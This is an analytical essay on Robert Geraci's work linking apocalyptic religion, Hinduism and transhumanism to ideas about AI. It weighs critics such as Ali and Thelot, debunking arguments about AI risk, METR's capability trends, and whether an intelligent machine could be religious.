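Most of the scientists call the festival Hindu or religious, but a substantial number insist that it is "cultural". Thomas and Geraci disagree with the latter group and classify the festival as religious. They use the same broad definition of religion, taken from Chidester, that Geraci applies to transhumanists, though they hardly need it here because the festival has a priest, prayers and gods.

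Thomas and Geraci also think the word "cultural" has a political effect. Many of the institute's scientists are Brahmins, members of the traditional priestly castes, and calling a Brahmin-led rite "culture" makes one form of Hinduism the norm on campus. The institute does not officially mark Christmas or Eid in any substantive way. Thomas and Geraci ask whether including everyone in the festival might silence some of them. They found little evidence of resentment, and Muslims and Christians were mostly comfortable taking part, though one Catholic joined only to please Hindu colleagues. But minority members who felt unable to object might not have told a visiting researcher either.

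The festival is good evidence that scientists can combine religion with laboratory work. It is much weaker evidence of what they expect machines to become, since an engineer can garland a lathe without having any view about superintelligence. During the ritual most people ignored the equipment, except to lean on it or put food on it, and nobody prayed to it.

### From national salvation to mind uploading

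*Temples of Modernity* (2018) places the festival in a longer history. The Reading Religion review lists the three parts of Geraci's argument: a mixture of religion, science and technology supported Indian nationalism before and after independence, Hindu images and rituals still matter in elite laboratories, and transhumanist ideas have begun to circulate among Indian scientists.

The nationalism was partly a response to British rule. Some Indians answered British claims of superiority by arguing that ancient texts proved their ancestors had advanced technology. Geraci heard this belief in interviews before Prime Minister Narendra Modi promoted it in public. Other nationalists saw science as religious work that would save the nation. They hoped technology would bring salvation to a country rather than to individual minds, and a scientist could work towards that without expecting to escape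 death.

Geraci does not think Indians are unusual in mixing science and religion. A reader of his book concluded in AI and Faith's *A Day to Honor Our Machines* that India had harmonised the two while the West kept them apart. But Geraci told the ISSR that he had found "local versions of global trends", and Thomas and Geraci note that New Yorkers hold an annual blessing of bicycles. This caution is sensible, but it makes India less useful as a contrast. The case for religious influence depends on differences between India and the United States, and by Geraci's account both mix religion with technology.

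Beliefs about mind uploading would be a better test. Most of the Indian scientists Geraci interviewed rejected the idea, though he found younger Indians looking into it. The rejection is weak evidence of a difference from America, since most of the engineers and scientists who wrote for the American *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 were sceptical too. The younger Indians' interest is a bigger problem for his argument, because most of them presumably did not grow up surrounded by American Protestantism. Apocalyptic Christianity may have helped to produce the idea of uploading, but people evidently do not need a Christian background to be attracted to it.

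In *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, Geraci follows transhumanism from the United States to India. According to the publisher's description in Atlantic Books' *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, the ideas have gained a foothold there, but Indian scientists and futurists have revised them and illustrate how "traditional Hindu values" could add to the world's thinking about AI. The description does not specify the revisions or the values. Geraci concludes that other visions should temper the apocalyptic one, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Robert M. Geraci, "Futures of Artificial Intelligence"*. He does not want to discard it completely. In his interview with AI and Faith, he allowed that promises of cosmic transformation might do some social good, but said that Silicon Valley should not be the source of all the values behind AI.

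He also said in the interview that the book ends by exploring how people could start to build more global solutions into the design of AI, as the chapter title *(Re)designing the Future* reflects. He wants designers and governments to draw on cultural resources from around the world. In AI and Faith's *#WhoWeAre Wednesday*, he said that consumerism, growth for shareholders, fear and international conflict, and economic efficiency now direct the technology. He considers these values insufficient and wants industrial and government policy to include religious and cultural values, with more attention to justice, climate change and the effects of mining for components.

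### Work with Kaplan and Song

Geraci and Stephen Kaplan describe some Hindu views of AI in their chapter "Hinduism and AI" (2024). Hindus often attribute consciousness to nonhuman things, so a conscious machine may seem less strange to them than to many Christians. According to AI and Faith, the chapter also describes some Hindus in Nepal who believe that people perform rituals badly in the Kali Yuga, the present age of decline, and that robots might perform them correctly. These believers expect Kalki, the final incarnation of the god Vishnu, to come as an artificial being and renew the world.

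The Nepali belief should surprise anyone looking to Hinduism for an alternative to apocalyptic thinking, because it has a corrupt present, a coming saviour and a renewed world, and the saviour is a machine. It differs from Moravec's forecast mainly in the machine's purpose, which is to perform rituals without mistakes rather than to house human minds.

Geraci has also worked on Christianity with Yong Sup Song, a professor whose projects have received funding from South Korea's National Research Foundation. One project, in 2020–21, compared transhumanism with minjung theology, a Korean Protestant movement concerned with poor and oppressed people. Later projects dealt with Korean theology as a resource for AI and with the role of faith communities in debates about artificial moral agents, machines that could make moral decisions. Geraci cites Song's work as an example of how religious ethics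 might help people build machines for purposes beyond power and profit. Minjung theologians and American Protestants draw different lessons from the same Bible, so a country's religion alone does not reliably predict what its people will want from technology.

### Ali's criticism

Studying other countries leaves open whether Geraci has described the American case properly. Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, argues that he left out race. Geraci said in his 2010 book that he would not deal with gender, class or ethnicity, and then wrote of "our traditionally religious concerns". Ali asks who "we" are. He sees the believers in Apocalyptic AI as overwhelmingly white, male and Western, and thinks Geraci presents their concerns as everyone's. Geraci writes about leaving the body behind without mentioning that skin is one of the main marks of race.

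Ali's second complaint concerns Geraci's treatment of Islam. European Christians formed their identity partly by treating Muslims as an enemy, including in their apocalyptic beliefs. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk whom several historians consider a source of modern ideas of progress, identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Christopher Columbus later shared Joachim's outlook and hoped to free Jerusalem. Geraci cites Noble on technology in the war against the Antichrist but does not say whom Christians meant by the Antichrist. He discusses the Islamic world only as a source of ideas such as alchemy.

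Ali builds a larger theory from these omissions. Europeans once ranked themselves as human and treated other peoples as less than human. Ali suggests that as those peoples win recognition as human, white Westerners try to keep their higher rank by becoming transhuman. He connects this with "White Crisis", his term for white people's anxiety when others challenge their dominance, and reads talk of existential risk from AI as part of the same response.

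The omissions are real, and they matter to Geraci's own question about where the beliefs came from. Ali's theory is harder to accept. He says that White Crisis is only one cause of transhumanism, but he relies largely on a similarity between two ways of ranking people, and similarity doesn't prove causation here any more than it did for Geraci. He would need evidence that racial anxiety drew people to the movement, such as what transhumanists wrote or when they joined. Interest among young Indians does not refute him, since people can adopt an idea for reasons unrelated to its origin, but it shows that white anxiety cannot explain all of the idea's appeal.

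Geraci and Robinson published the criticism in a symposium they introduced, calling it a "powerful remonstrance" and saying that it revealed the importance of critical race theory to their field. Geraci's research on India answers part of the criticism. Colonial rule is central to *Temples of Modernity*, and in 2024 he described how European scholars used the study of religion to support empire. In southern Africa, for example, colonisers said the Khoikhoi had a religion in times of peace and denied it when they wanted Khoikhoi land. But he applies this history mainly to how people might one day treat intelligent machines. His account of Moravec and Kurzweil in the same article is still about Christianity and does not discuss race or Muslims as Christendom's enemy. Ali knew about the work on Japan and Hinduism when he wrote, and thought it made the thin treatment of Islam more noticeable.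 *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali 2024) takes his argument further.

### Whose values, and how?

The proposal to bring Hindu values into AI requires somebody to decide which values are Hindu, a problem Geraci knows well from Bangalore. Thomas and Geraci criticise scholars who let one author's religious views stand for a whole community, and they showed how easily a Brahmin rite can come to be treated as everybody's culture. A company that asked the scientists of the Indian Institute of Science for Hindu values would hear from a small, privileged group. If it asked the government instead, it might get the nationalist view that India is fundamentally Hindu, which many Indian Muslims and Christians would reject.

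Hindus who write about AI also draw on different sources. *An Advaita Vedanta Approach to Agentic AI Identity and Governance* (2026), by the IBM researcher Kush Varshney and two co-authors, applies one school of Hindu philosophy to AI agents. In an article on AI, the magazine Hinduism Today (2026) instead offered reassurance by citing the Industrial Revolution and the treaties on nuclear weapons, examples that a secular historian could also have used.

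Even engineers who agreed on a value could disagree about what to build. A designer committed to non-violence, which is important to many Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, could reject all military uses of AI or accept a weapon that kills fewer people than the one it replaces. Many secular engineers also already share most of the goals Geraci names, such as justice and protecting the climate. To show that a tradition adds something, he would need a case in which designers who followed it made a different choice from those who did not.

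Putting values into policy may be more practical than putting them into machines. Geraci has contributed to the science and technology working group of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which prepares advice for the governments of large economies. A law can bind a company even if its shareholders would prefer to ignore the value behind it. But legislators in a country with several religions would have to justify the law to people who do not share the religion that inspired it, and they would probably argue about its effects on jobs, safety or the climate rather than about Hinduism.

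## What the religious reading says about AI risk and human-level machines

People often treat the resemblance between AI forecasts and apocalyptic religion as a reason to disbelieve the forecasts. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks the origin of a belief rather than the evidence for it. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises: forecasts of superintelligence have the form of an apocalypse, they got this form from religion, and forecasts that got their form from religion are unreliable. If all three are true, we can conclude that the forecasts deserve little trust without knowing anything about computers.

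Geraci defends the first premise with his four-part comparison and the second with his claim of Christian descent. In summer 2026 he offered some more direct evidence for the second. He told the theologian Ilia Delio, in Hunger for Wholeness' *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, that Moravec, who was not a Christian, used many biblical allusions in his 1999 book, probably deliberately. He also thought Moravec's wife was a pastor. If so, Moravec knew where his language came from, but he may still have reached his conclusions some other way and chosen familiar words to present them.

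Geraci does not accept the third premise. In 2024 he called technological immortality "transparently religious" and added that "I neither support nor reject" the old or the new promises of it. He told Delio that he was "on the fence" about superintelligence. He could not believe the economics in Moravec's book. Moravec expected everyone to own shares in the robot companies, and Geraci saw no reason why the inventor of a robot that could do all work would hand over the shares. He thinks superintelligence will come before superabundance, if it comes at all, because people have not learned to share. This objection is about human behaviour and does not depend on whether religion influenced Moravec.

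The third premise is doubtful because a belief that resembles a religious one can still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe expanded from a single dense beginning, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s radio astronomers detected the faint radiation that the theory predicted, and after that the resemblance hardly mattered. A belief's origin matters more when the believer can offer no evidence or argument for it.

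### Writers who accept the third premise

Thelot cites Geraci on the paradise Moravec and Kurzweil describe but goes further than he does. Thelot divides end-of-the-world stories into six stages, from a soiled world to utopia, and finds all six in current talk about AI, with the AI researcher replacing God as the rescuer. Thelot concludes that policymakers should give warnings about AI less weight, and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears they reveal. Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. But no such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Most of the predictions come from the Abrahamic religions, so their failure is a good reason to distrust people who date the end from scripture, but a poor guide to a machine that companies are trying to build.

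*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* uses a more modest version of the premise, that religious narratives may warp people's judgement of AI without their noticing. The essay suggests that this led the philosopher Toby Ord, who has compared the main threats to humanity's survival, to overrate AI relative to climate change. Such bias is possible, and researchers could test for it by checking whether people steeped in these narratives give higher estimates than others with the same information. But warnings about climate change also describe human wrongdoing, a coming catastrophe and a need to change course, so if resembling a religious narrative counts against AI researchers, it also counts against climate scientists. One could reply that climate scientists have better evidence, but that reply relies on comparing the evidence, not on the religious resemblance.

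Other critics use religious language, but their argument is about the motives of people who warn of extinction. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, discusses Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con*. Bender and Hanna complain that extinction scenarios make AI seem "godlike", and that some of the people issuing them are advertising their own products. Johnson adds the example of Amazon's Super Bowl commercial in which Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth several times. The argument works against an executive who is raising money, but Bender and Hanna grant that some people who sign the warnings are sincere.

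In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains that some people in AI safety take the arrival of superintelligence as "an article of faith". By "faith" he means belief without enough evidence. He compares these people to biologists who discuss living dinosaurs without explaining how anyone would bring them back. His complaint is fair, but the remedy is to look at the evidence, and the history of Christianity has no bearing on that evidence.

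### Extinction without salvation

A warning that AI will kill everyone is a hard case for Geraci's concept of Apocalyptic AI. Johnson mentions one example, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The forecast in its title includes no glorious new world or transformed bodies, and a person can believe it without ranking the mind above the body, so it is not Apocalyptic AI by the four elements.

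Geraci and Robinson also use "apocalypse" in its everyday sense, which covers nuclear war and ecological collapse, and this links warnings of extinction more closely to the religious reading. They write, correctly, that many people now interpret developments in AI with human extinction in mind. But Geraci's evidence for a Christian origin concerns promises of paradise, so a critic who uses it to discredit a warning of extinction is switching between two meanings of "apocalypse".

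Johnson sees a closer likeness because preachers and AI doomsayers both tend to say that some people will survive if a condition is met, whether that is repentance or engineers giving AI human values. But a doctor's warning about smoking is conditional too, and a warning would be useless if nothing could prevent the harm. A better argument for the religious reading is that many people hold both the fear and the hope. Yudkowsky, for instance, warns of extinction and is also a transhumanist, so his hopes may fit Geraci's pattern even though his warning does not.

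The warning of human extinction may also be too modern to have come from Revelation. The introduction to *X-Risk*, Thomas Moynihan's history of the subject, describes extinction as an idea that "first had to be discovered". In Revelation the old earth passes away but the saved live on and God's purpose for them succeeds, whereas extinction would leave nobody to save and serve no purpose.

Some recent scenarios are even less like an apocalypse, because nothing sudden happens in them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses two. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses, that build up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines do more of what people used to do. Jedlička thinks both are unlikely to unfold as written, because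 they leave out organised resistance of the kind seen when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12 and Hollywood writers bargained over AI in 2023. He bases this conclusion on the history of technology, without relying on whether the scenarios resemble scripture.

### A trend that anyone can check

The other hard case is a forecast that starts from measurements. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 this horizon was about an hour. METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

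At that rate the figure grows about tenfold in a year. METR tests what the models can do, whereas Kurzweil inferred from the growth of computing power that intelligence would follow. A critic might still put METR in the same tradition, because Kurzweil also argued from a doubling curve. But METR's report does not depend on any of Geraci's four elements, and a sceptic can test the models on other tasks.

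The religious pattern can still shape how people interpret the curve. Geraci writes that the Singularity rests on "faith that technological progress is inevitable and exponential". METR's results support exponential progress over the period it measured, but they don't show that progress is inevitable, since a shortage of chips or a government order could slow the trend. The results are also irrelevant to mind uploading, because no software task can show whether a copied mind would be the same person.

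Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a machine as intelligent as a human always seems to be in the future, and suggest that AI can therefore be seen as a millenarian project, like movements that await Christ's return. The comparison was easier to make when AI had made less progress. Researchers can now point to tasks that a machine failed last year and completes today, while a group waiting for the Second Coming has no similar way to measure how close it is.

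### Anxiety behind hope and despair

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, compared the optimism at a transhumanist event with the despair she found in an online discussion. The optimists expected technology to give people mastery and a good life, while the pessimists expected machines to dominate them. In Geraci and Robinson's summary, Singler argues that anxiety is at the root of both views, because even the optimists' hope comes from worry about the present.

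When discussing the history of transhumanism, Geraci told Delio that J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley began writing about salvation through science in the 1920s, after the horror of the First World War, and that Huxley returned to the theme after the Second. Americans of that period feared that the world might end at any moment, and they thought technology had almost unlimited potential, for good or ill.

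Singler's account explains more than Geraci's four elements do, since it includes people who expect no paradise. But it does not show whether hope or fear is justified, because anxious people are sometimes right. Singler does not use the religious comparison to dismiss anyone. She told Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that "religion" should not be "a dirty word", and that technologists who scoff at it ignore thousands of years of thought about the questions they are asking.

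### Futureproofing Humanity

Geraci turns to existential risk in *Futureproofing Humanity* (2026). The book began as a college class, he explained in Hunger for Wholeness' *Future-Proofing Humanity and Building a Global Mind with Robert Geraci*. Engineers future-proof a product so that, unlike the telegram, it keeps working and suits later conditions. Geraci applied this idea to the human species. He taught units on genetic engineering, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and only later saw that urban design belonged with them.

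The book criticizes futurists who say that only enormous investment in technology can save humanity from dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and AI. They also hope that these technologies will make people immortal and carry them to other stars. Their fear of extinction thus supports the old promise of salvation. Delio's endorsement of the book mentions an early figure in this history, Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who wanted humanity to take on the "Common Task" of resurrecting the dead.

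Geraci's suspicion is most reasonable where the remedy is much bigger than the danger. Deflecting an asteroid takes telescopes and a spacecraft, and does not require making people immortal. A settlement on Mars is harder to judge, since it could be a dream of heaven or simply a precaution. The argument does not fit people who cite existential risk when they call for companies to stop building superintelligence, because they are asking for less technology.

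Geraci thinks people need myths to make sense of a complicated world, and he counts the idea of science as a neutral arbiter as one of them. He objects to the story people now tell through their machines, governments and economies because it is violent. He looks for a better one in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, a Mesopotamian poem about a king who seeks eternal life after his friend dies, fails to get it, and comes home to his city. Geraci thinks the poem celebrates civilization, which he calls imperfect but worthwhile, though most readers concentrate on the search for immortality. In his view, a responsible myth would commit people to keeping civilization going and improving it.

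An example from Geraci's conversations with Delio suggests what this might mean in practice. Knox College burns its prairie every year to keep trees from taking over, as Native Americans did on the plains for some two thousand years. The burn is a technology that preserves a place through repeated work instead of promising an escape from it. Geraci also thinks people will have to invent solutions to some of the problems they have made, including climate change.

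The myth is a vague guide to policy because almost everyone in the debate claims to be protecting civilization, including the people who want to settle Mars and the people who want to halt AI research. Geraci also worries that someone brought up to care about the community will stop doing so when a technology company offers $400,000 a year. He told Delio that he keeps running into this problem, and he did not offer a solution. He favours regulating companies that chase profit, and he cites Adam Smith in support of redistributing wealth. Laws of this kind would probably achieve more than a new story, though the public has to want them first. Jedlička gives another reason to take stories seriously. He argues that people may disrupt society because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it arrives.

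### Would an intelligent machine be religious?

In his 2024 article "Religion among Robots", Geraci asks how people would recognise a machine that was their equal. They can't check for consciousness, because they can't define it well even in themselves. He proposes looking for an interest in religion, because people use religious beliefs and practices to understand the world and find meaning in it, and a robot as sophisticated as a person would need something similar. Some temples already have robots that chant mantras, but only because engineers programmed them to. Geraci is waiting for a robot that asks to take part, perhaps by taking communion or being counted in a minyan, the quorum for Jewish public prayer.

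Religious talk alone would be weak evidence. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine decided that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, partly because it mentioned God and called itself a spiritual person. Google had trained it on human writing, which is full of such statements. A request to join a church is a harder test, but a model trained on enough conversion stories might make one too. Another problem is that atheists might fail the test even though they are human. Geraci avoids this problem by including secular activities that take on religious significance, but that also makes the test easier for machines.

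A contributor to the same issue of the journal *Zygon* argued that an intelligent machine would probably not be religious. The objection draws on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who thinks religion began with physical activities such as singing and dancing together, which release endorphins, the brain's own painkillers, and bind a group. In his account, doctrines came much later, when people lived in large settlements and had to cooperate with strangers. A machine has no endorphins or tribe, and it might think thousands of times faster than a person and understand its own workings completely, so it might never feel the uncertainty that sends people looking for meaning. The contributor was more open to the idea of a religious machine on theological grounds, since God could choose to address any creature able to respond.

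The two sides partly mean different things by AGI. Geraci means a robot that matches people in free will and emotion as well as intellect, and a robot so much like a person might well be drawn to religion. If AGI means only the full range of human intellectual abilities, the objection is more convincing. A machine could do any intellectual work a person can and have no interest in prayer, so Geraci's test would fail to recognize it as AGI.

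Geraci's reason for raising the subject before any such machine exists is moral. Colonisers let their own interests decide whether they judged the Khoikhoi to have a religion, and he fears that people will judge machines in the same way. In 2019 the Southern Baptist Convention ruled out human worth or moral agency for any technology, present or future. Even recognising that machines have a religion might not help them, because later colonial governments allowed religious freedom and studied local beliefs in order to rule more effectively.

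The comparison with the Khoikhoi is a useful warning about who gets to decide, but the Khoikhoi were plainly human, and the colonisers ignored the evidence. An honest observer might not know whether a machine is conscious. Wrongly denying that it is could leave a conscious being in slavery, and the opposite mistake could give a company legal protection for a product that feels nothing.

### Machines that share our values

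Researchers who work on value alignment try to make AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse. They usually fear that a powerful machine will not share human values. Geraci instead fears that machines will "share our values all too well" and pursue power and profit instead of a just world. He wants people to decide which values they want in AI, even if they do not live up to those values, and he thinks religious ethics from several cultures could help.

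This is a good point about the word "our". A system that faithfully served a greedy owner would be aligned with that owner, and the result could still be terrible for everyone else. But the usual fear remains, because engineers can't give a machine just values, as Geraci proposes, until they solve the technical problem of reliably giving it any values at all.

### How near is AGI?

In the 2024 article, Geraci wrote that AGI was still "far away on the horizon" despite the excitement over ChatGPT the year before. He argued that a language model does not know anything and assembles a possible answer partly at random.

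That description no longer fits. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. That same month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave what he calls "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

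Geraci could answer that proving a theorem is no sign of free will or emotion, which his definition of a human-equivalent machine requires. By the ordinary definition, his judgement of how far away such machines are looks worse now than when he made it. He could give up that judgement without changing the rest of his argument, because his comparison with apocalyptic religion never depended on it.
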